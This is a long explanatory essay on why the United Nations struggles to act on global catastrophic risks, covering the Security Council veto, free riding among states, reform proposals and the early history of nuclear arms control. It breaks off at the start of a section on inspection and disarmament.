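# Why the United Nations struggles to act on global catastrophic risks

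## How the United Nations takes decisions and what catastrophic risks require of it

The United Nations is an association of 193 states. Fifty-one governments founded it in 1945, at the end of the Second World War, through the UN Charter, a treaty that commits members to keep the peace and to work together on economic, social and humanitarian problems. The organisation has no army of its own and cannot raise taxes, but it is the only political body that seats nearly every government, so people look to it when a danger could reach everyone. Its record on such dangers is uneven. Governments working through the UN and its agencies eradicated smallpox and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They have not removed the dangers from nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases, despite discussing nuclear disarmament there for eight decades and negotiating over emissions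 for more than three.

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that could kill or seriously harm people on a worldwide scale, such as a nuclear war, an extreme pandemic or a loss of human control over advanced AI. Researchers draw the line in different places. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, count only risks that could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity, which today means some 800 million people. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, set a far lower bar: harm to tens of millions of people, or costs in the trillions of dollars. COVID-19 clears the lower bar easily and falls well short of the higher one. The lower bar is more useful for judging the UN, because nothing in the organisation's lifetime has killed a tenth of humanity, and smaller disasters and near misses are all the evidence there is. (An existential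 risk is narrower still: it threatens human extinction, or a drastic and permanent curtailment of progress.)

### Who can decide what

Four kinds of institution take decisions in the UN's name, though press reports often treat it as one body. Only the Security Council can order an unwilling state to change its conduct.

| Body | How it decides | Whom the result binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council (15 states) | Nine votes in favour and no permanent member against | All UN members, if the Council chooses to make the decision binding |
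| General Assembly (193 states) | Simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Almost nobody, apart from decisions on the UN's own budget and internal affairs |
| Treaty conference | Usually consensus | States that ratify the treaty |
| Specialised agency, such as the World Health Organization | Varies, mostly by majority or two-thirds | Varies; most of the output is advice and technical standards |

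Five states sit permanently on the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Any permanent member can defeat a substantive resolution by voting against it. The great powers of 1945 made this veto a condition of creating the UN. Abstaining does not count as a veto. Any seven members can also block a resolution by not voting for it, so drafts sometimes fail without a veto.

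Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member must comply. It has occasionally used this power to set general rules. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, requires all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. The Council could therefore, in principle, order states to do a great deal about a catastrophic risk if enough of its members agreed that the risk was a threat to the peace and none of the five permanent members vetoed the decision.

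In the General Assembly each state has one vote and none has a veto, so Tuvalu, with some ten thousand people, has the same vote as India. But the Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations, which a government may ignore without breaking any law. The main exception is the UN's budget, which the Assembly sets along with each member's share. Members have a legal duty to pay these shares, known as assessed contributions.

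States that want binding rules without going through the Council negotiate a treaty. By default, international law lets a conference adopt a treaty text by a two-thirds vote, but most conferences on large dangers work by consensus, adopting a text only if no state formally objects. This is practical because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and an important state that is outvoted may not ratify. The drawback is that any participant can hold out for a weaker text.

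The specialised agencies each have their own founding treaty, members, budget and governing body. They mostly gather data, set standards and assist governments that ask for help. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a somewhat stronger power, since its assembly may adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that reject them within a set period. Members that do not respond are therefore bound, whereas a treaty binds only states that actively consent to it.

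The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, can draw attention to a problem, mediate, publish reports and convene meetings, but cannot bind states, send troops or levy contributions. Article 99 of the Charter also lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council any matter that may threaten international peace. António Guterres did so over Gaza in December 2023, but two days later the United States vetoed the ceasefire resolution that followed. Any permanent member can also block a candidate for Secretary-General, because the Assembly appoints on the Council's recommendation.

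### Shared goods and the temptation to let others pay

Even if no state had a veto and every state would gain if all of them acted, states might still fail to act. Suppose ten states face a common danger, and each can take a protective step that costs it 10 and is worth 3 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten act, each spends 10 and receives 30, a gain of 20. But a state that acts alone spends 10 and receives only 3, a loss of 7.

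A state still loses 7 by contributing, even when others contribute too. If nine states already contribute, the tenth gets 27 if it does nothing and 20 if it contributes. Whatever the others do, a state that considers only its own balance does better by not contributing, so ten such states end up with nothing, although they could have had 200 between them. Economists call a benefit that reaches states whether or not they contributed a global public good, or more plainly, a shared good. A state that enjoys the benefit while leaving others to provide it is free riding.

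Voting rules matter less in this example than one might expect. If the ten states vote on a proposal that everybody must pay, each stands to gain 20, so each votes yes under either majority rule or consensus. A state could still avoid paying if it can vote for the text and then decline to ratify it. Consensus becomes an obstacle only when interests differ. If one of the ten got no benefit, it would lose 10 under the proposal and would object. The other nine could still buy its agreement by giving it 2 each. The reluctant state would then come out 8 ahead, and the nine would keep 18 each, slightly more than the 17 they would get by going ahead without it.

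A smaller pact can also be stable. If four states act, each gets 12 at a cost of 10. If one left, the other three would get only 9 each and would stop too. The state that left would lose its net gain of 2, so it stays. A pact of five is less stable. Each member has a net gain of 5, but a state that leaves gets 12 without acting, because the other four still benefit enough to continue. The pact shrinks to four, and the ten states together gain 80 instead of the 200 they would gain if all of them acted. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, published the general version of this result in 1994. When cooperation would bring the largest gains over acting alone, an agreement that no outside power enforces tends to keep few members.

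Not all dangers follow the arithmetic of the ten-state example. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts shared goods by how each state's contribution affects the result. A stable climate depends on total effort, because every tonne of greenhouse gas counts the same wherever it comes from. The ten states illustrate this case, where free riding is most tempting.

Eradicating a disease such as smallpox is a weakest-link good, since the virus can return from the last place where it circulates. If the ten states in the example received their 30 each only when all ten paid, the tenth state would choose between 20 and 0, and it would pay. In such a case, governments hold back because they doubt that the others will do their part or because they cannot do their own. The last cases of a disease may be in a country too poor or too disrupted by war to eliminate it. Money and technical help will do more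 in such a country than penalties.

Protection against an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one state with the right spacecraft can save everyone. If the strike would do that state more damage than the mission would cost, it has reason to launch without waiting for others to contribute. It is harder to settle who gets to decide on a deflection, because one that only partly succeeds could move the point of impact from one country to another.

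Avoiding nuclear war calls for mutual restraint. Holding back costs little money, but a state that holds back while its rival does not may lose a great deal, so it will want verification, a way to check that others are keeping an agreement. Barrett's fifth type is coordination on common standards, where states mostly want to do whatever the others do and have little incentive to cheat.

### Three senses of volatility

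All these calculations assume that states know their costs and benefits and that these do not change. These assumptions are often wrong, and "volatility" refers to at least three separate problems.

Shocks to prices or security, such as a war that cuts off grain exports, a jump in the oil price or a sudden attack, create urgency, which can help states reach an agreement. They also drain the budgets of the states they hit and can enrich others, such as a producer of the same commodity that is far from the conflict. A state that profits in this way may not want calm to return.

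Governments may not know how much of an activity will trigger a catastrophe, and laboratory experiments suggest that uncertainty about this threshold badly damages cooperation. Uncertainty about who will gain can instead make cooperation easier. A state that expects to lead in a new technology will resist limits on it, but a state that cannot tell whether it will lead or trail has a reason to accept rules it could live with in either position.

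Governments also reverse national policy. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and announced a second departure in January 2025. In the pact of four states above, each member contributes only because the other three do, so a single change of government could end it. Partners who foresee this will trust a promise less, even before anyone breaks it.

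### Four explanations for inaction

The UN has rarely produced binding action on catastrophic risks. The most familiar explanation is the veto, which lets any of five states block action by the Security Council, the only UN organ that can bind all member states. If the veto is the main cause, failures should cluster in matters that reach the Council, and bodies without a veto should do markedly better.

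Free riding should also make failure worst where the result depends on the combined effort of all states, and milder where one state can achieve it alone or where it depends mostly on a few states.

A third answer is that some states gain from volatility, because they earn more when prices jump or win leverage when their neighbours feel unsafe. These states would lose from the stability that the UN tries to supply, so an offer to split the costs fairly will not win them over. If this answer is right, the states that obstruct a measure should be the ones that profit from its absence. Motive is hard to prove, though. A state that profits from a crisis may have other reasons for its vote, and its stated reasons deserve consideration before anyone infers a hidden one.

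The remaining explanation is that member states vote for the UN to act but then withhold the authority, staff or money it needs to do so. Rhodes and Kemp observed that formal intergovernmental bodies are generally short of resources already, that some are overstretched, and that each new forum makes it harder for poorer states to attend them all.

The four causes overlap. A state may refuse to contribute funds because it hopes others will pay, or cast a veto because it profits from the crisis. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether a different voting rule would have changed the result if every state's interests had stayed the same. If a majority vote would have bound the states that refused, the rule is largely to blame. If those states would have stayed outside the agreement or ignored it, the cause lies elsewhere. Which is more likely usually depends on a state's outside option,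 meaning what it can do alone or with allies if talks fail.

### What the UN's own survey found

Between February and May 2024, the United Nations (2024) surveyed governments, companies, civil society groups and academics for its first Global Risk Report. It asked them about 28 risks and what they thought stood in the way of acting on them. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. Only 83 of these came from member states, one per government, so the other 110 governments gave no usable answer. Risk experts and academics supplied 39 per cent of the responses and civil society 35 per cent. Nearly half the respondents came from Europe and North America, and 7 per cent from Central and Southern Asia, where about a quarter of humanity lives.

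The organisers gave each respondent five of the risks at random. They asked how able multilateral institutions (a wider group than the UN) were to spot each risk, to make it less likely and to limit the damage, on a scale from 1 to 7. The lowest averages went to:

- events in or from space, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts (3.6)
- breakdowns in cybersecurity (3.9)
- the spread of terrorist, criminal and other non-state groups (3.9)
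- false information, deliberate or not (4.0)
- the erosion of state sovereignty, by which the UN meant governments that fail in their basic functions (4.0)

AI and other frontier technologies scored 4.1, while a new pandemic and weapons of mass destruction each scored 4.2. Inaction on climate change scored best, at 4.8. At most about 200 people rated each risk, so a gap of a tenth of a point means very little. A more reliable finding is that respondents thought institutions were better at spotting dangers, with an average of 4.7, than at reducing them or limiting the harm, which both averaged 4.1.

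Respondents could also pick up to two barriers for each of their five risks. They picked weak governance or coordination 1,568 times, lack of political consensus 1,388 times, lack of trust and accountability 1,026 times, inadequate funding 640 times and misaligned incentives 589 times. When asked which kind of action works best, they put joint action by several governments far ahead of every other kind.

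The barrier counts are not reliable evidence for or against the four explanations. The list of barriers included neither the veto nor free riding. A respondent who blames the veto and one who blames a real clash of interests could both tick "lack of political consensus". Respondents answered anonymously and faced no consequences for their answers, and an official who favours joint action in a questionnaire may work for a government that opposes it in negotiations.

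Opinions also cannot measure danger. The severity scale stopped at "extremely severe", so a disaster that kills a million people could get the same rating as one that kills a billion. That may be part of why weapons of mass destruction ranked only 16th in importance and AI 17th, both below pollution and inequality.

Opinion also changes quickly. The second edition came out on 15 September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*, it draws on about 1,300 responses from February to April of that year and includes a caution that the rankings measure perceptions. The United Nations summary of the new edition lists biorisks and new pandemics as the risks whose perceived importance fell most since 2024. Memories of COVID-19 had faded, but it is hard to think of anything about viruses that changed enough in two years to justify the drop.

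Headlines also distort the survey findings. allAfrica's headline *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* was based on a 16-place rise for large-scale war. Xinhua specified in *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) that the rise was in imminence, meaning how soon respondents expected the harm. Respondents still rated inaction on climate change the most important risk. They thought multilateral institutions were least prepared for technological risks, ranking AI and frontier technologies 24th and cybersecurity 26th of the 28 risks for preparedness.

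### Which risks have binding rules

In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp, then researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, mapped the rules covering eight groups of hazards and two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. Such a map is better evidence of what states have agreed to than opinion is. The table sets out their main findings on particular hazards.

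| Risk | Binding rules in 2019 | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Several treaties, among them the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections | Arsenals still large enough to darken the sky and ruin harvests; little planning for the aftermath |
| Chemical weapons | A ban, with inspections | Unclear limits on chemicals for law enforcement |
| Biological weapons | A ban | No inspections |
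| Pandemics | WHO's International Health Regulations | Weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement | Weak compliance; no plan for abrupt, self-reinforcing change |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | A ban on hostile use only | No binding rules for civilian use |
| Asteroid impact | None specific to impacts | Preparation for a strike |
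| Super-volcanic eruption | None | No global organisation with a mandate |
| AI as capable as a human across the board | None | The whole subject |

The dangers that governments had known about longest were covered by the most law, but Rhodes and Kemp judged most of even this law inadequate because it lacked enforcement. They made an exception for the ozone treaties, which they called effective. Their entries on pandemics and AI are now out of date. States adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, and the General Assembly has since set up a scientific panel on AI, which can assess the technology but cannot regulate it.

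A binding rule is a poor guide to how well states manage a risk. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are both sweeping, but they had very different support. The chemical ban had an organisation with about 500 staff, a budget of about €70 million a year and a system of inspections. The biological ban had a support unit of three people, and attempts to negotiate inspections had failed in the early 2000s. Without verification, states that agree to restrain themselves have to guess what the others are doing.

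Asteroids are the opposite case. No treaty obliges anyone to deflect one, yet Rhodes and Kemp found reasonable coverage of detection, warning and research on deflection, mostly through space agencies and scientists who report to a UN committee. This is roughly what Barrett's scheme predicts for a good that one capable state can supply. Respondents to the UN survey, however, ranked space events last for preparedness, though that category also included solar storms. Super-volcanic eruptions received less attention than asteroids, even though Rhodes and Kemp estimated that they occur about once in 17,000 years, compared with once in several hundred thousand years for a globally catastrophic asteroid impact.

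Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to these risks, or even to watch for new ones. Among other remedies, they proposed exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would agree in advance to step up action rapidly once warning signs of a catastrophe appear. Such a treaty would spare governments from negotiating during an emergency, but they would still have to agree beforehand which signs count and who confirms them. A state that expects to bear the largest burden once the treaty is triggered has good reason to ask for a high threshold.

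## The Security Council veto and the attempts to limit it

### The bargain of 1945

The veto replaced a rule that was even easier to abuse. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the governing council could block a decision, and the League was often deadlocked. In February 1945, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed at Yalta to reserve this power for the permanent members of a new council. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research group Security Council Report, describes what happened when they took the formula to the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter.

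Many smaller states objected to the veto. Some argued that it violated the equality of sovereign states, or that naming permanent members would leave the UN unable to adapt when power shifted. They also objected to letting a great power block even the peaceful settlement of a dispute. The great powers refused to concede. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, warned the other delegates that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy of the draft.

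The great powers made threats to secure the veto, but they also had reasons for wanting it. The League of Nations had faltered without the United States, and a great power that could be outvoted on war and peace might stay out of the UN too. The conference's four sponsors (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) said they could not be expected to act on so serious a matter when they had opposed the decision. The veto would also stop the Council from ordering a war against any of them. In *Venezuela, Gaza, Ukraine*, the law scholars McIntyre and Paige (2026) harshly criticize the veto but agree that its designers meant to rule out UN action against the major powers and to let those powers check one another.

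These arguments do not all hold equally well today. No permanent member has left the UN, whereas Germany, Japan and Italy all left the League. The veto probably helped, though a great power has other reasons to stay. The fear of having to fight in somebody else's war is now a much weaker argument for the veto. Under the Charter, members were supposed to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but none ever did, so the Council cannot make anyone join a war it authorises. The danger of a war against a permanent member has grown. Governments signed the Charter three weeks before the first nuclear test, and all five permanent members now have nuclear weapons, so a UN-backed war against one of them would itself be a global catastrophic risk.

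### How the Charter protects the veto

Article 27 of the Charter creates the veto, without using the word, by requiring "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for every decision except procedural ones, such as what to put on the agenda. A permanent member can also veto a decision to treat a matter as procedural, and then veto the matter itself. Diplomats call this the double veto.

Article 27 places one limit on the veto by requiring a state that is a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement of it. Security Council Report cites research that found eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. Hardly any state has abstained under the rule since 1960. UN members called for full adherence to it in the Pact for the Future, a declaration of September 2024, but nobody has settled what counts as a "dispute"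 or a "party". The rule also does not cover sanctions or military force, so even if it were strictly observed, a permanent member could still veto the Council's strongest measures in a dispute to which it is a party.

Articles 108 and 109 of the UN Charter cover amendment. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly (129 of 193 members) must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council can call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto the call. But the conference's proposals take effect only after the same ratification. A single permanent member could therefore block the abolition of the veto by not ratifying it, even if the other 192 UN members did.

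### Who has used it

The Soviet Union cast the first veto on 16 February 1946, on a draft about the withdrawal of foreign troops from Lebanon and Syria, according to Security Council Report's *The Veto*. The UN's own record, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list, gives the date of each veto, the draft and who vetoed it. The totals below come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) on The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates a handbook on the Council. They leave out two vetoes on candidates for Secretary-General because the official record of those private meetings did not name the states responsible.

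| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990 to 7 April 2026 | Total | Of which against new UN members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 | 51 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 232 | 88 | 320 | 60 |

Russia and China have each cast at least one more veto since then, against a September 2026 draft resolution on monitoring sanctions on Iran. On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara, according to AP's *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. This brings the total to at least 323 vetoes on 267 proposals.

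Use of the veto has depended largely on who could count on a majority, since a state that can win the vote doesn't need to veto. Until the mid-1960s most UN members leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. Then dozens of former colonies joined. The United States cast its first veto in 1970 and has vetoed more than any other country since, most often to protect Israel.

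The 1990s had the fewest vetoed drafts of any decade, with ten. The permanent members cast 36 vetoes in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the ten years that followed. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto since December 1989. China now uses its veto more often, but since 2007 it has done so only alongside Russia.

Few of these votes were about global catastrophic risks. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) groups by subject the 58 draft resolutions that permanent members vetoed between 2000 and September 2025. Syria and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict account for 37. Only four dealt directly with weapons of mass destruction or the climate: two on North Korea, one on weapons in outer space and one on climate and security. The four on Ukraine arguably belong in this group too, since that war involves a nuclear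 power. The votes alone are therefore weak evidence that the veto is to blame for the UN's record on catastrophic risks.

### Vetoes that nobody casts

Votes are a poor guide, however, partly because a permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have passed, as the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains. On 11 March 2026 the Council rejected a Russian draft calling for a halt to fighting in the Middle East. The draft received only four votes in favour, five short of the minimum, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN Security Council fails to pass Russian resolution on Middle East* (2026), so it would have failed even if the United States had voted for it. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, nonetheless reported an American veto.

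A more serious problem is that governments plan around the veto. If sponsors could predict every veto and cared only about passing resolutions, they would never submit a draft that would be vetoed. The number of vetoes would fall to zero, but the permanent members would have as much control as before. Diplomats speak of a "hidden" or "pocket" veto when a threat, spoken or merely expected, keeps a draft from a vote or weakens its text. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as places where such threats prevented meaningful action against mass killing.

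The war in Gaza shows how vetoes can weaken a resolution. The United States vetoed two drafts in October and December 2023. On 22 December the Council adopted a resolution that demanded more humanitarian aid but did not address the fighting itself. It counts as a success in the statistics, but Patman, in *Veto power stalls UN action on crises*, calls it watered down.

Some vetoes, however, prevent very little. The Procedure of the UN Security Council notes that Council members accuse one another of forcing votes on drafts they know will fail. Russia has defended itself in similar terms, arguing that many vetoes result from tactical struggles in which one side wants to make the other look bad. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but a sponsor who expects a veto may well want the publicity.

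Nobody has catalogued the pocket vetoes, in which the threat of a veto keeps a draft from reaching a vote. Most leave no written trace, because sponsors usually circulate a formal draft only when they expect it to pass. This makes it hard to tell how often the veto has prevented action on catastrophic risks. For example, the Council has never voted on a draft ordering the five permanent members to give up their nuclear weapons. Any sponsor would have expected a veto, but might also have expected the five to ignore the order, so we can't tell whether the veto is the reason there has been no vote.

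The veto also affects how members share the gains from an agreement. In *Voting and vetoing* (1996), the economist Eyal Winter modelled a committee that bargains over a benefit when only some members have a veto. In equilibrium (when no member can do better by changing its strategy alone), the members without a veto get nothing. In the Council, for example, a resolution that all five permanent members support needs the votes of only four of the ten elected members. If one of the four asks for a larger share, the five can turn to any of the other six, and this competition drives the share an elected member can get for its vote towards zero. Real elected members do better when they stick together, since seven of them can block any resolution.

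### Voeten's model of acting without the Council

The argument so far has assumed that nothing happens after a veto. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, the political scientist Erik Voeten (2001) drops that assumption and asks what changes when one very powerful state can act anyway, alone or with an ally.

Suppose the Council is discussing how hard to press a dictator over a weapons programme, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 100 (remove the programme by force). In this example, the United States wants 100 and Russia wants 0. Each country loses one point for every step between the actual outcome and the outcome it wants.

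1. If the United States can act only through the Council, a veto leaves the outcome at 0. Russia likes that best, so it vetoes everything.
2. Now let the United States act alone. It gets its 100, but pays a cost worth 30 points in money, casualties and lost support. Losing 30 is much better than losing 100 by doing nothing, so the threat is credible.
3. Russia's veto no longer produces 0. It produces 100, the outcome Russia likes least, and any resolution below 100 is now an improvement for Russia.
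4. The United States will refuse anything below 70, because acting alone costs it only 30. Both sides therefore gain from any deal between 70 and 100. If they settle on 85, each is 15 points better off than it would be if the United States went alone.

Russia still has its veto and has not changed its mind about the dictator, but it agrees because the alternative has become worse. The United States does not usually get exactly what it wants either, because it would rather compromise than bear the burden of acting alone. But if an ally takes on enough of that burden to reduce the American part from 30 to 10, the United States will accept nothing below 90.

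Doubt about the threat can prevent a deal. Suppose Russia thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would act alone. If Russia vetoes, it expects to lose 60 points (a 60 per cent chance of losing 100, and otherwise nothing). It would lose 85 by accepting the compromise at 85, so it vetoes. If the threat was real, the United States then acts alone, and both end up worse off than under the compromise. In this example, no deal is possible unless Russia puts the chance at 70 per cent or more, because the United States will not accept less than 70. In Voeten's model, too, states can act unilaterally even when every state involved would have preferred to avoid it.

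Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applies the model to Syria. In 2013 the United States threatened air strikes over the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons. Russia, which had already blocked three resolutions on Syria, negotiated a plan with Washington to remove the weapons, and the Council endorsed it unanimously that September. In 2003, by contrast, several members doubted the case for war in Iraq, and the United States invaded after failing to get a resolution authorising it.

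Voeten's model depends on other states disliking what the powerful state would do alone. This holds for bombing, but not for most shared goods, which states are glad to have others provide. If the United States threatened to cut its own emissions unless China signed a climate treaty, China could refuse and still benefit from the cuts. On such issues, a threat works only if it hurts the other states, as a tariff would. The mechanism may therefore explain how the Council sometimes gets past a veto on weapons issues, but it is unlikely to help with climate or disease control.

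### Going round the Council

The oldest remedy for the veto is Uniting for Peace, a resolution the General Assembly adopted in November 1950, during the Korean War. Under it, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including armed force. Any nine Council members can refer a case to the Assembly, and nobody can veto the referral because it counts as procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session. The Council has invoked the resolution eight times and the Assembly five.

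In the autumn of 1956, the Security Council referred two crises to the General Assembly after vetoes blocked its own action. On 30 October the United Kingdom and France vetoed two draft resolutions on the fighting in Egypt, then sent forces to seize the Suez Canal. On 4 November the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on its invasion of Hungary. The Assembly called for withdrawal in both cases. British and French troops left Egypt within weeks, and the Assembly sent the UN's first armed peacekeeping force there. Soviet troops stayed in Hungary. The procedure was the same, but the United States was putting heavy financial pressure on Britain, and no country had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union.

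Later sessions have produced results when the Assembly did not need the offending state's consent. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage that Russia's invasion had caused in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of European states, set one up six months later. In 2016, without invoking Uniting for Peace, the Assembly had created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. But its demands for a Russian withdrawal from Ukraine and a ceasefire in Gaza did not stop either war.

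### Promises of restraint and the debate after each veto

Other reformers have asked the permanent members to limit their use of the veto voluntarily. French officials began working on the idea in 1999, after NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without going to the Council, where it expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the five agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The same year, small and medium-sized states launched a code of conduct. Its signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, a wording that includes "credible" because Britain insisted on it.

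By March 2026, the French-Mexican proposal had 107 supporters and the code of conduct had 130. France was the only permanent member to support the proposal, and only France and the United Kingdom had accepted the code. Neither country had cast a veto since 1989. China, Russia and the United States, which had cast every veto since then, had accepted neither pledge. The pledges cover only atrocities, so a permanent member could sign both and still block a resolution on a pandemic or an AI system out of human control.

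Liechtenstein led a more modest attempt, resolution 76/262, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must now meet within ten working days to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France co-sponsored the resolution. It does not require the vetoing state to explain itself, but by the end of 2025 every state that had cast a veto under the new procedure had chosen to speak. The Assembly met over the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), ten working days after the vote.

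Vetoes have become more frequent since the resolution, despite the prospect of a public debate. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library lists nine vetoed drafts in the four years before the resolution and seventeen in the first three years and five months after it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the increase, and there might have been even more vetoes without the debates, but it is hard to see a deterrent effect in these figures. The debates do put each state's reasons on record, and some delegates want every debate to lead to an Assembly resolution.

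### Enlarging the Council

States have also tried to change who sits on the Council, and have succeeded once. In 1963 the Assembly voted to add four elected seats, raising the total from eleven to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the amendment by 1965. Permanent members will sometimes give in to a large majority, at least when the change does not threaten their veto.

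A new round of formal negotiations began in 2009. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, want more permanent and more elected seats. A rival group that includes Italy, called Uniting for Consensus, opposes new permanent seats. Arab states want a permanent seat, and African states want two permanent seats, with a veto for as long as any member has one. In August 2025 the Assembly carried the talks over to its next session. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the Group of Four's complaint that the year had produced no substantial outcome and that states were still not negotiating over a text. In March 2026 Security Council Report thought an amendment to expand or end the veto was unlikely any time soon.

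A larger Council might be more representative, and governments might then accept its decisions more readily, but it would not necessarily act more often. Suppose each permanent member vetoes one draft in ten, independently of the others. With five vetoes, 59 per cent of drafts would avoid a veto. With eleven (the present five, the Group of Four and two African states), the figure would fall to 31 per cent. In practice, allies tend to object to the same drafts, so the drop would be smaller. The Group of Four has offered to have new permanent members not use the veto until a later review, which would avoid the problem in the meantime.

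### Would abolition produce action?

Patman thinks that pressure from the wider membership could still force a more radical change, making Assembly resolutions with two-thirds support binding on every state, with no veto. This would remove the legal obstacle, but it would also let the 129 smallest states, with less than a tenth of the world's people, bind China, India and the United States. The usual reply is that an outvoted great power would ignore the resolution.

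The Korean War is a rough test of what the Council can do when no veto stands in the way. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the Council because the defeated Nationalist government still held China's seat. When North Korea invaded the South that June, no Soviet delegate was there to cast a veto, and the Council voted to recommend that members help the South. An American-led force then fought under the UN flag. But the United States had committed air and naval forces hours before that vote, and the Soviet Union did not consider itself bound by it. The Soviets armed the North and secretly sent pilots, while China, whose Communist government had no seat, sent a huge army. The war ended three years later with the front line close to the original border.

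Great powers do not always obey even the binding decisions they have voted for. With American support, the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, in 1966 and 1968. In 1971 the US Congress passed a law that let companies import Rhodesian chrome anyway.

Voting rules still matter in some cases. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal of the UN's authority to send aid into northern Syria from Turkey, and four days later the Council settled for six months. The aid lorries needed the Council's permission but no help from Russia, so under majority rule they would have had the full year. In 2026 the draft on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz won eleven votes (Bryce-Pease, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Strait of Hormuz resolution*), as did the draft on monitoring the Iran sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto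 US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*), and both would have passed without the veto.

Abolishing the veto would matter most where the Council authorises something that other states are willing to carry out, such as aid, an inquiry or a panel of inspectors. It could also strengthen sanctions on a great power by obliging countries that now stay neutral to join in, if they complied. It would matter least where a great power must change its own conduct, by dismantling warheads, closing coal plants or halting a dangerous AI project, because the outvoted state could refuse. It might also stop paying its UN dues or leave the organisation.

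Comparing the Security Council with and without the veto requires imagining today's great powers without it. The Charter makes that almost impossible, because all five permanent members would have to ratify the change. Governments prepared to do so would already be far more willing to be outvoted, and many of the draft resolutions they now block would probably pass under the existing rules.

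## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to disputes over sanctions monitoring

### The American offer of 1946

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals and keep atomic energy for peaceful uses. Its members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Only the United States had the bomb. *A forerunner of the NPT*, a retrospective by Goldschmidt, a scientist who advised the French delegation, puts the American arsenal at about half a dozen bombs in the middle of that year.

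The American plan began in a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspection alone would fail because a country could use its reactor fuel plants to make bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their alternative, an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any other such plant would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to guess its owner's intentions. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain too much if the scheme broke down and governments seized whatever was on their soil. The consultants also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in an isotope that would make it useless for bombs, but other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that this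 was impractical.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He left more of the mining and refining to private industry and put far more emphasis on punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in the speech, which Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He wanted to remove the veto on this subject only. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for a long debate in the Security Council.

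In return the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once the control system was working.

### Which should come first, inspection or disarmament?

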